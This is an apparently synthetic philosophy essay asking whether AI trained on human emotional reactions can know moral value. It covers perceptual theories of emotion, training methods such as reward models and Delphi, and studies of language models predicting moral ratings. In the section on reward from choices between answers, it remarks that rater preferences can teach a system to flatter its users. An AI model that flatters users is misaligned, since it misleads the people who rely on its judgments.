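# Can AI trained on human emotional reactions know moral value at second hand?

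## What do emotions have to do with knowing moral value?

Moral epistemology is the study of how people come to know right from wrong. Sentimentalism, an old family of views in this field, gives emotion a leading role. Many sentimentalists hold that feelings such as indignation, guilt and admiration are a source of moral knowledge, or at least of decent grounds for moral belief. Some compare becoming aware of an injustice by feeling indignant to becoming aware of a colour by seeing it. A chatbot may feel nothing, but it learns from a vast written record of what people felt and from people's ratings of its answers. Whether this gives it knowledge of moral value (the goodness, badness, rightness or wrongness of acts, people and states of affairs) depends partly on what emotions do for the people who have them.

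If a hospital clerk found a dying patient's private letters and read them aloud to amuse colleagues, most people who heard about it would feel indignant, and some would laugh. If the patient never found out, the patient's distress could not explain the indignation, because there would be none. A description of what the clerk did would be enough to make people indignant, and they would say that the clerk did something wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether people recognize the wrongness through their indignation, feel indignant because they have already noticed the wrongness, or have a feeling that is itself part of what makes the act wrong.

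### Emotion as a kind of perception

Döring's *Seeing What to Do* (2007) compares emotion to sight, using the example of a toddler who is harshly punished for accidentally dropping his ice cream. A bystander becomes indignant and steps in to protest. Döring argues that the protest makes sense only if the indignation represents the punishment as unjust. The indignation therefore has content that can be correct or incorrect, like a visual experience. The punishment seems unjust to the bystander, much as a cat seems to be on a mat to someone looking at it. On this view, called the perceptual theory of emotion or perceptualism, an emotion presents its object as having a value, as sight presents an object as having a colour.

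Something can seem true to a person who doesn't believe it. A person who knows that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still sees one as longer. Döring compares this to an example from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, in which Fiona has studied frogs and knows they are harmless but fears them anyway. If her fear were a judgment that frogs are dangerous, she would be contradicting herself. Her fear seems more like the illusion, in that frogs appear dangerous to her even though she knows they are not. Cases like Fiona's are a large part of why many philosophers gave up the judgment theory, which equates emotions with value judgments. Massin, in *The reactive theory of emotions*, still counts it among the dominant theories in the field.

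Döring also denies that an emotion is just an evaluation with feeling added. Two friends at a zoo both consider the gorilla dangerous, but only one is afraid, because the other trusts the bars. Then the calm one notices that the cage door is open and becomes afraid. He would still say "the gorilla is dangerous", but on Döring's view his mind now represents something different, because the danger now affects something he cares about. Not everyone will accept this, but if it is right, the same sentence can report two different states of mind, which poses a difficulty for any learner that has only the sentences.

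Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, defends the perceptual theory against the judgment theory and other competitors. On her view, as Kurth, Crosby and Basse put it in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*, to be disgusted by maggot-infested meat just is to perceive the meat as disgusting.

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) sets aside emotions proper, because they typically arise after something has already attracted or repelled a person. He writes instead about affect, the more basic experience of appeal and repulsion. He claims that appropriate affect discloses value that is already there, and that people who lack it become "aspect-blind", so the world looks more neutral to them than it is. One of his examples is an experienced target-shooter who winces and misses on first aiming at an animal. Johnston thinks the revulsion discloses something about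 damaging a body, and that learning to hunt is partly learning not to attend to it.

Johnston argues against projectivists, who hold that the world contains no values and that people project their feelings onto it. He claims that affect makes an action intelligible to the person acting. Someone with a strong but feelingless urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise would find the urge baffling, whereas nobody is baffled by their own revulsion at cruelty. Johnston's explanation is that only the revulsion presents something as bad. Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that projectivists may be able to explain the same facts equally well, and that affect might disclose objective values without literally sensing them. Johnston expects some readers to call the result a standoff, and on this argument alone that seems about right.

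Johnston also says that a chess master's interest in the game directs his attention and lets him see deep into a position, while the programs of the day, Fritz 6 and Rebel 10, relied on brute calculation without any such interest. He did not think that computers' ability to beat every human player counted against his account of how humans play. But a chess game has a result that settles who played better, however the players chose their moves, and there is no such result to settle whether the clerk did wrong.

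Jesse Prinz also compares emotions to perception, but he has a very different picture of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Prinz thinks that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, and that emotions represent whatever their function is to detect. Anger at a theft represents the theft as the sort of thing that provokes disapproval in the angry person, and Prinz, a relativist, thinks that to be wrong is to be that sort of thing. On this view, indignation at the clerk can be accurate, but it detects a relation between the act and the indignant person.

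### What a feeling can justify

In *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, Milona and Naar separate two claims that people tend to conflate when they compare emotion with sight. The psychological claim is that emotions are experiences of value. The epistemological claim is that these experiences ground moral knowledge much as sight grounds knowledge of one's surroundings. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

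Döring's bystander takes her indignation at face value and judges the punishment unjust. She does not reason that she is indignant, that her indignation is usually accurate, and that the punishment is therefore unjust. The claim is that her feeling supports the judgment immediately, meaning without an argument, and that this support is basic, meaning it does not depend on another source. Milona and Naar contrast this support with testimony, which gives a hearer grounds for belief only because someone had grounds other than testimony.

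Immediate support can still be weak, and it is defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel it, as Fiona's study of frogs cancels whatever support her fear once gave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tappolet thinks it obvious that fear of a dog lends some initial support to the belief that the dog is fearsome. But that is a weak claim, and it takes a further argument to show that such support is ever enough for belief. Döring leaves open exactly when a person has the right to take an emotion at face value.

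Döring is stricter about people who lack the feeling. Suppose someone's irritating behaviour is so over the top that it becomes amusing, and a friend fails to see it. From the behaviour's salient features, the friend might still work out, by probability or by recognising a pattern, that it is probably amusing. Döring calls this a prediction and holds that, strictly speaking, the friend cannot ascribe amusingness at all. She does not extend the point to every value, since danger, for example, is fairly easy to infer from an open cage. She also offers no classification of values that would show whether injustice is like amusingness or like danger in this respect.

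Several philosophers think the comparison between emotion and sight fails at the point where perceptualists need it. Michael Brady points out that if a man says there is a dog outside, nobody asks him why, but if he says he is afraid of the dog, it is natural to ask. We expect reasons for an emotion, whereas a perception normally ends the demand for them. Brady adds that it seems like cheating to count the fear itself as evidence that fear is appropriate.

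Perceptualists answer that an emotion rests on a prior state, which philosophers call its cognitive base. To fear a dog, for example, a person must see it, hear it or believe that it is there. The emotion presents the value of the plain facts that the base supplies. In the encyclopedia's example, a man believes that a friend told someone about his peculiar hobby. His anger presents the friend as having wronged him, which goes beyond the claim that the friend told someone. The anger can therefore add support for this further claim, provided that the underlying belief is sound. An indignant hearer who has to explain herself will naturally cite the letters and the dying patient, not her own indignation.

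I think this reply works, but it has a drawback. A reaction is only as reliable as the person's understanding of the facts. Someone who wrongly believes the patient had asked the clerk to read the letters out will feel no indignation, and we can learn nothing from their calm about what the clerk actually did.

The dependence of emotions on concerns is a harder problem for perceptualism than their dependence on facts. A broken vase saddens only someone who wanted to keep it, and indignation at the clerk presumably requires some concern for privacy or for the dying. Elsewhere, the influence of desire discredits an appearance. If a rock looks like gold to a prospector only because he longs for gold, its looking that way justifies nothing. A perceptualist can require that the concerns behind an emotion be sound. But then something has to show which concerns are sound, and if that is not another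 emotion, emotions are no longer the foundation. This serious objection applies directly to the case of the clerk. The people who laugh may lack a concern they ought to have, or the indignant people may be too fussy about paper, and counting the feelings on each side will not show which.

Knowledge requires more than justification. Milona and Naar imagine a person whose brain lesion makes her hallucinate a red apple when there happens to be one in front of her. Her belief is true and may be justified, but she does not know the apple is there, because she is right by accident. An emotion would likewise have to be right non-accidentally to give knowledge. In ordinary sight, the apple causes the experience of the apple. Wedgwood objected that the belief about what the clerk did causes the indignation, and the wrongness itself seems to play no causal role. Milona and Naar conclude that perceptualists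 can meet this difficulty and several related ones, but only by taking on controversial commitments.

### Fitting and unfitting reactions

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object really has the value that the emotion presents it as having. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, use envy as an example. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, your envy may be fitting, because the colleague has something desirable that you lack. Being petty or bad for you would not make the envy less fitting. Conversely, if a demon threatens to hurt anyone who does not admire it, you have an excellent reason to admire it, but your admiration would not be fitting, because the demon is not admirable.

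Amusement presents something as funny, and indignation presents something as wrong. The letters that drew laughter at the hospital may well be funny. If they are, the colleagues' amusement at the letters is fitting, and a stranger's indignation at the clerk may be fitting too, without any conflict between them. It may still be wrong to laugh, but that has no bearing on whether the letters are funny. Laughing at the letters therefore doesn't amount to approving of the clerk. Anyone trying to learn about right and wrong from people's reactions has to know which value each reaction presents and which object it concerns, and a transcript will often leave both unclear.

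### Two rival theories

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni agree with perceptualists that emotions are experiences of value, but they locate the value in the attitude rather than in its content. *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* explains their idea by comparing emotion with belief. One person may believe that it will rain while another merely supposes it. Both have the same thing in mind, but believing is a way of taking it as true. Similarly, Deonna and Teroni hold that fear is a way of taking something as dangerous and anger a way of taking something as offensive. On their account, to fear a dog is to feel one's body preparing to forestall its impact, and to be angry at a person is to feel one's body preparing to retaliate. The anger is correct if and only if the person is offensive.

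In their favour, people ordinarily treat fear, anger and joy as different ways of being concerned with things, much as desiring differs from believing, whereas perceptualists treat them as a single attitude with varying contents. Perceptualists can answer that sight and hearing are a better comparison, since these may be one perceptual attitude with different contents. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because on either theory indignation at the clerk is an experience of value that can be right or wrong about its object.

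Jean Moritz Müller and some others reject both views and hold that an emotion is a response to value that the person is already aware of. Someone who hears the clerk's story first becomes aware that the clerk has wronged the patient, and their indignation is a response to that awareness. The earlier awareness can itself be a feeling. According to *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism*, some theorists describe it as a perception-like feeling of value.

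Suppose ten thousand people hear about the clerk and write down how they reacted. If the perceptual theory is true, emotions are how people perceive value, so each report of indignation records such a perception, though perhaps an unreliable one. If emotions are responses to value that people have already noticed, each report records an effect of that earlier awareness, and the feeling may not match what they noticed. A tired nurse may see that the clerk did wrong and feel nothing, and another hearer may feel more outrage than she has noticed grounds for, because her friends are outraged. The reports would then misrepresent what people noticed, even if everybody described their feelings honestly. A flat remark such as "those letters were private" might come straight from the earlier awareness, and so deserve more weight than a page of outcry. Which theory is right therefore affects which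 parts of the record a learner ought to trust.

### What moral value might be

It also matters what the readings are readings of. Philosophers have given three broad accounts of what moral value is.

| Moral value | The clerk's act is wrong if | Indignation at it is fitting if |
|---|---|---|
| consists in actual reactions | people disapprove of it, or would on hearing of it | it reflects such a settled disapproval |
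| consists in reactions under ideal conditions | informed and impartial people would disapprove of it | those people would share it |
| is independent of reactions | it is wrong whatever anyone feels or would feel | the act is wrong |

The simplest version of the actual-reactions account says that an act is wrong only when somebody in fact disapproves of it. Nobody defends this version, because it implies that an undetected murder isn't wrong. More careful versions appeal to dispositions, so that something is wrong for Mary if she would disapprove of it were she aware of it. Prinz holds an account of this kind. It allows the same act to be wrong relative to people who disapprove of it and right relative to people who approve. It also seems to imply that slavery would become right if people came to approve of it, when it is more natural to say that people would have become worse.

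The ideal-conditions account avoids this, since an informed and impartial spectator may disapprove of slavery however popular it becomes. Its classic source is Adam Smith's eighteenth-century theory of the impartial spectator. The spectator is hard to describe, however. If the description uses moral terms ("a just observer"), it presupposes the moral truths that the account was meant to explain. If it uses only neutral terms ("calm, informed, without a stake in the matter"), it is unclear why such a person's reactions should bind anybody, or why all such people should react alike. Hume partly explains the authority of these reactions. People correct their first feelings because uncorrected feelings keep contradicting one another in society and conversation, and the corrected point of view has authority because it solves this shared problem. Both this account and the actual-reactions account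 make value response-dependent, meaning that it consists in how certain people would react under certain conditions.

On the independent account, value does not depend on our feelings. Johnston holds this view, and Tappolet regards it as a natural fit for her theory. It makes the best sense of the thought that everybody could be wrong, but its defenders must explain how feelings track such independent facts. Prinz and Johnston together show that the comparison with sight does not force a choice between the accounts, though the choice will determine what it could mean to disagree with everyone's feelings.

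If an AI system trained on thousands of reactions to people like the clerk labels a new case wrong, it may be perceiving value at second hand, through the feelings of the people whose reactions shaped it. It may be relying on testimony, like someone who believes an act is wrong because others have said so. Or it may be inferring wrongness from facts about how people react, using a premise that links those reactions to value.

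## What do AI systems learn from human emotional reactions?

Indignation at the clerk affects an AI system only through something indignant people produced, such as a comment, a rating, or a choice between two answers. Developers train a system by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the output closer to a target. The target may be the next word of a comment, the emotion a viewer reported, the verdict a crowdworker gave, or the answer a rater preferred. Most chatbots go through more than one kind of training, and each kind preserves different information about the people who produced the data.

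### Text in which people voice their reactions

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict the next word of a text, in a stage called pretraining. The model works through an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the word that came next would have received a higher probability. If commenters often write "that's disgusting" under stories about people who expose a patient's secrets, the model will learn to give those words a high probability after a new story of this kind. To predict such reactions well, it has to learn which features of a story go with disgust and which go with laughter.

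Some of this writing comes with explicit verdicts. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists the codes that commenters answer with: "YTA" means that the poster is in the wrong, "NTA" means that the poster is not, and others mean that everyone is to blame, that nobody is, or that the commenter needs more information. Commenters often add their reasons and express emotion. A model trained on such a thread gets the verdict, the feeling and the reason together, but only in the words people chose to post.

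Several teams have looked for traces of this learning inside language models using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. Passages about each kind of concern already produced a distinguishable pattern of internal activity after pretraining alone, and the further training altered these patterns.

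Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six simple classifiers on models' internal activity, one for each of the five foundations above and one for liberty. Each classifier picks out a direction in that activity. The six directions had an average similarity of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they overlapped more than the directions for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The overlap appeared early in pretraining. Its arrangement seemed to follow statistical patterns in the training text and showed no sign of the grouping that the psychological theory predicts, although the test was too small to rule that grouping out. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the tension between moral concerns rather than a verdict that has already resolved it.

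Tracing a particular verdict to particular people is harder. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes a search of OLMo-2-32B's public training data for phrases that also occurred in the model's moral answers. Most matches came from pretraining text, though later training stages accounted for a larger share in other languages than in English. But a shared phrase is weak evidence of where a verdict came from. The researchers suggest that text from later stages may match more often simply because it has the same explanatory style as the answers.

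*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that human writing already relates fear, anger, joy and shame to one another in many ways, and that a model trained to predict that writing may inherit these relations without having emotions itself. Researchers can sometimes change a model's output by strengthening an internal feature that corresponds to an emotion, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to predict text. Better evidence of emotion would be internal states that depend on what has happened to the system itself and that the emotional content of its training text cannot fully explain.

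### Labels for feelings and for moral verdicts

Researchers can also ask people what they feel and train a model on the replies. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, collected 61,046 videos that lasted about 14 seconds on average and removed the sound. Crowdworkers watched each video, chose the emotions it evoked most strongly from a list of 27, such as admiration, anger and awkwardness, and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. About 13 people labelled each video, and the researchers trained models to predict the whole spread of their responses. For 68.9% of the test videos, the best model's top-ranked emotion was among the three that viewers had reported most strongly. Random guessing would have scored 11.1%, and always guessing amusement 35.7%.

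These labels come closer to a record of felt emotion than any other training material described here, but they do not include what the emotion was about. If one of the videos showed the clerk reading the letters aloud, a viewer might rate their anger at 7 and their amusement at 3, and a model trained on those numbers would have to guess what angered the viewer and what amused them.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked which of two videos was more pleasant to watch. Nine people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed, so this second dataset contains no contested cases. They then tried to predict the rankings from the emotions viewers had reported for the same videos. Joy alone predicted 51% of the rankings, about the same as chance, while all 27 emotions together predicted 89.6%. A training scheme that kept only whether a reaction was happy or unhappy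 would lose most of that information.

Moral verdicts can serve as labels too. The best-known example is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built to predict people's ethical judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Given a short description, it returned a short verdict. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its public online demo received more than four million queries.

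The team trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments compiled from existing datasets. In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples held back from training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. They take this as evidence that general-purpose language models have a limited moral sense and need explicit moral teaching.

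That conclusion now looks doubtful. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied an algorithm to models that had only been through pretraining. Without any human labels, the algorithm searches for a set of verdicts that the model can easily predict from one another. It did better on Delphi's own collection of judgments and on another benchmark than every pretrained model and chatbot in the comparison. Training a model on the resulting verdicts worked about as well as training it on human ones, or better. Since the benchmarks consist of human verdicts, ordinary text had probably already taught the models much of what a crowd would say.

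Delphi's labels also reflect feeling less directly than they appear to. About 1.5 million of the 1.7 million come from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of short rules of thumb for everyday behaviour. Annotators chose the grade, from "very bad" to "very good", that best matched the rule's original judgment of an action, so they could answer correctly even if they found the rule silly. They also estimated what portion of people probably agreed. Neither question was about how the annotators themselves felt about the action.

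### Reactions as reward

In the routes above, the model learns to predict a person's response. Developers can also use responses as rewards. The system produces an output, a person's response determines its score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

People can supply the reward without knowing it. A developer could point a camera at users, have a program score their smiles and frowns, and train a system to produce more of whatever makes people smile. Video platforms already use less intimate signals, such as engagement and watch time. Mazeika and colleagues note that recommender systems rely on these because they are easier to obtain than measurements of viewers' wellbeing, and that material that makes people envious or angry can hold their attention very well. People have little reason to fake or exaggerate a reaction that nobody asked for, but such reactions are very ambiguous.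 Someone who smiles at the clerk's story may be amused by the letters, embarrassed, or polite to the person telling it, and a reward based on smiles would treat all three alike.

For chatbots, the usual source of reward is a choice between answers. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score, written r. The scores predict choices by this formula:

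P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two answers have the same score, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is 1/2. If A scores one point higher than B, r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A gap of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the observed choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Mazeika and colleagues used the same formula for their pairs of videos, with a score for pleasantness.

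If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether those 73 found A slightly better or found B appalling. If 99 out of 100 raters prefer another answer because its layout is a little tidier, the best-fitting gap is about 4.6. A trivial advantage that nearly everybody notices can therefore count for far more than a question on which people are bitterly divided. Developers can ask raters how much better one answer is, but the formula doesn't use their replies.

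These choices are reactions to the system's answers, whereas Delphi's labels, the video labels and comments about the clerk concern the act, or a description or film of it. Suppose that a chatbot offers two replies to a question about the clerk, one condemning and sneering, the other more lenient but courteous. A rater who is indignant at the clerk might still pick the lenient reply because the other one is rude. If the clerk asked the question, the clerk may pick the more forgiving reply, and choices like this can teach a system to flatter its users. The reward model receives the choice but not the reason for it. To separate the raters' view of the clerk from their preferences about writing style, a developer would need many pairs of answers that differ only in their verdict.

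### What gets lost

Suppose that 100 people rate the wrongness of what the clerk did on a scale from 0 to 10. Sixty are appalled and give it a 9, and forty shrug and give it a 2. A common training method penalises a model by the square of the distance between its prediction and each rating. For a prediction x, the average penalty is

0.6 × (9 − x)² + 0.4 × (2 − x)²

The penalty is smallest when x equals the average rating, 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. It is 11.76 at that point, compared with 19.6 for a prediction of 9 and 29.4 for a prediction of 2. The model therefore learns to predict 6.2, a moderate disapproval that none of the hundred people felt.

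This happens because the penalty is the square of the distance. If it were the plain distance, the best prediction would be 9, the median, and the forty people who shrugged would not affect it. A model that has to predict the whole spread, as in Mazeika and colleagues' first dataset, can represent that most people gave a 9 and a large minority a 2. Pretraining on text also preserves the spread, since a language model can give a high probability to a disgusted reply and a fairly high one to an amused reply.

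How well 6.2 represents the act's wrongness depends on what moral value is. If wrongness consists in people's actual reactions, the act is wrong to very different degrees for the two groups, and 6.2 is accurate for neither. If wrongness is independent of reactions, 6.2 may just combine the reactions of people who noticed it with those of people who missed it.

Averaging removes some information, and some training material never records how strongly people felt, why, who they were, or whether they were reporting their own reaction.

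| Training material | Strength of feeling | Reason for it | Who reacted | Own reaction, or a guess at others'? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online text | Only as the wording conveys it | Often stated | Whoever posted | A mixture |
| Emotion labels on videos | Rated from 1 to 10 | Missing | About 13 crowdworkers per video | Own |
| Delphi's judgments | Five grades, in the largest source | Sometimes implied by a rule | Mostly educated, white US crowdworkers | Often a reading of what a rule implies |
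| Watch time or smiles | Only indirectly | Missing | Whoever uses the product | Own |
| Choices between answers | Missing | Missing | Hired raters or users | Depends on the instructions |

A missing reason matters most when the system handles a new case. Two people may both give the clerk a 9, one because the letters were private and the other because the patient was dying. If a nurse then reads a healthy patient's letters aloud, the first person will be just as indignant, while the second may care much less. A model can't predict this difference from their identical ratings of the clerk. It can only learn it from other cases that involve privacy or illness but not both, or from text in which people explain their reactions.

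It has also been difficult to find out whose reactions Delphi learned. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi's creators described their crowdworkers as varied in age, gender and background without giving evidence. The later account by Jiang and colleagues includes the demographics and describes the workers as primarily educated, white and from the US. The public version of Social Chemistry 101 still lacks this information, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) relied on demographics obtained from the dataset's creators. It analysed 400 of the rules, each labelled by 50 annotators, which is enough to compare groups. One or two labels per rule would not be enough to distinguish a local custom from a widespread conviction.

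### How well models predict people

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared the moral ratings of GPT-3.5 with those of human participants on 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives the correlation as 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Some researchers took results like this as a sign that language models could stand in for human participants.

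Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too similar to text in the models' training data. They reworded 30 of them, changing a few words or sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. For example, a man who cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became a man who does it "to shave him". They had 374 US participants rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, a small version of GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on the results of psychological experiments.

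The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. On average, the rewording shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4's by 0.42. People's rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35, while GPT-4 rated them 3.86 and 3.81.

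This is good evidence that, for these four models, a high correlation on familiar scenarios can hide a failure to register what a sentence means. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because all four are several generations behind the models in use in late 2026 and the researchers tested only 30 scenarios. Some of the rewordings are also bizarre, such as one in which a person closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed widely about many of the new versions, so the human average that the models missed was often a compromise between differing ratings, like the 6.2 for the clerk.

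Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, compared models with individual people instead of relying only on correlations with the average. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing and chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus, to make 555 scenarios. There were also 555 US participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating for each scenario five times and averaged its estimates.

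GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, which put it closer to the group average than every one of the 555 participants. Later models did almost as well:

| Model | Average error (points on the 0–9 scale) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when limited to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
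| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, however, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own ratings. In the clerk example, a model that predicted the average of 6.2 would beat all one hundred people, since sixty of them would be 2.8 points away from it and forty would be 4.2 points away. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is really a person's estimate of a shared standard, so people and models were doing much the same thing. This is plausible for eating in church but less so for the clerk, where someone can think the act was very wrong while knowing that many others would not. The study concerned manners, not morality, and the researchers do not claim that the models have a human-like understanding of either.

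GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, perhaps because they pictured hymns and prayers and the model's estimate reflected someone reading a novel. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, although it is a considerate way to talk there. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

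In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested whether models can tell which moral concerns a text expresses. A sentence about heartbreak at seeing children separated from their families, for example, expresses care. They used more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 annotators gave to over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. Because annotators often disagree, the researchers used a Bayesian method that jointly estimates how reliable each annotator is and which label is probably right. They then treated each model as one more annotator.

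Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral concerns that the method counted as present, while people missed 52.7%. They also reported an absent concern in 16.1% of cases, against 10.1% for people. The rankings are rough because only six trained coders labelled the Reddit comments. On fairness in those comments, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked below the middle of the group. The task also tested whether the models could recognise moral concerns in text, and someone can recognise that a commenter is appealing to loyalty without having any view on whether loyalty matters in that case.

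### When emotion words change the verdict

If a model has learned its verdicts partly from emotional writing, the emotional words in a question may affect its verdict even when the act stays the same. Saim and Jiang (2026) tested this on seven models in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* They took 4,678 contested situations from r/AmItheAsshole and made two further versions of each, giving the narrator a positive emotion in one and a negative emotion in the other. For example, a narrator who bought a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter did so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. The models rated how morally acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

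In most of the models, positive emotions raised the ratings and negative emotions lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, a small model, where the average shifts were +1.21 and −1.15. In GPT-5.1 they were +0.12 and −0.24. Some emotions broke the pattern. Remorse led models to rate acts as more acceptable, and relief led them to rate acts as less acceptable. These exceptions make some sense, because remorse suggests that the narrator recognises a fault, and relief may suggest that the narrator expected to get into trouble. An emotion word can carry real information about a person, so not every shift is a mistake.

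That defence is weaker against Saim and Jiang's second test, which used 1,008 claims about what a person is entitled to expect. The claims come in groups of four that differ by a few words. Each group has two reasonable claims and two unreasonable ones, and all four received the same emotion. In one group, a woman expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. The researchers counted a reversal when the unreasonable claims got a higher average rating than the reasonable ones.

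Reversals were much rarer in the more capable models. Negative emotions caused them in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B and 19% for Qwen-3-8B, but only 4% for Gemini-3-Flash and 3% for GPT-5.1. Positive emotions caused them in 11%, 18%, 3% and 4% of groups, respectively. The researchers report that the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims shrank in up to 58% of groups, but this is weaker evidence than the reversals because random variation in the ratings could shrink the gap about half the time.

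Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. The average rating was 3.82 for the original, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, and only one of the four people showed the pattern typical of the models. Four raters are too few to establish how people in general respond, but if the result holds up, the smaller models have learned an association between emotion words and verdicts that people do not apply so crudely. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1 was steady because it has learned to set irrelevant feeling aside or because it is insensitive to emotional cues even when they matter.

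## Could a model of human reactions perceive value at second hand?

Someone who checks her make-up with her phone's camera sees her own face, although the light reaching her eyes comes from a screen. Yetter-Chappell (2018), in *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, argues that people see things through many more devices than common sense allows. She changes an ordinary case of seeing one small step at a time. A person whose brain projected every image onto a second retina would still see a hawk outside the window. Moving one of the two projections out of the head produces something like a mirror, and replacing the mirror with a camera and a screen produces the phone. Yetter-Chappell finds no step at which the person stops seeing the object. Neither delay nor lost detail makes a difference, since people see stars as they were in the past and a colour-blind person still sees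 the strawberries in a bowl.

The argument that an AI system perceives value at second hand has the same form. Suppose the perceptual theory is true, so that people who feel indignant at the clerk perceive that the clerk did wrong. A system trained on their indignation is then connected to the wrongness through them, much as the woman is connected to her face through her phone. It may not matter that the go-betweens are people. Yetter-Chappell discusses a man who repeats the sounds of a lecture so exactly that a listener can't tell the difference, and she thinks the listener hears the lecture through him. She admits that it seems odd for one agent to be another's sense organ, but she finds it hard to say what rules it out. On this view, the people who reacted to the clerk would be the system's sense organs.

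### Detection by covariation

Jesse Prinz's theory helps this case because it allows a detector to represent something without describing it. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* quotes his comparison of emotions to fuzz busters, the devices that warn drivers of police radar. A fuzz buster's beep represents radar because radar reliably causes it and because the makers set up the device for that purpose. Prinz thinks emotions represent values in the same way, because the bodily changes they register vary with some matter of concern, such as a danger or a loss.

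If detection requires nothing more, a gadget that flashes whenever a radar detector beeps also detects radar, and a system whose ratings rise and fall with people's indignation detects wrongness. Prinz is a relativist, so on his view the system would detect wrongness for the people whose reactions it learned from.

However, covariation does not always survive being passed along. Suppose that wrongness comes in degrees, that it has a correlation of 0.7 with people's reactions, and that their reactions have a correlation of 0.7 with the system's ratings. If the two correlations are a and b, the correlation between wrongness and the ratings can lie anywhere between

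ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If people's reactions correlate with wrongness at 0.7, and the system's ratings correlate with those reactions at 0.7, the correlation between the ratings and wrongness could be anywhere from about 0 to 1. It would be about 0 if the system had picked up only the part of people's reactions that is unrelated to wrongness, such as how shocking a story sounds. If both correlations are 0.95, the lowest possible value is about 0.8. A system can therefore count as a second-hand detector of wrongness only if both correlations are high, and nobody can measure the first without some independent way of telling what is wrong.

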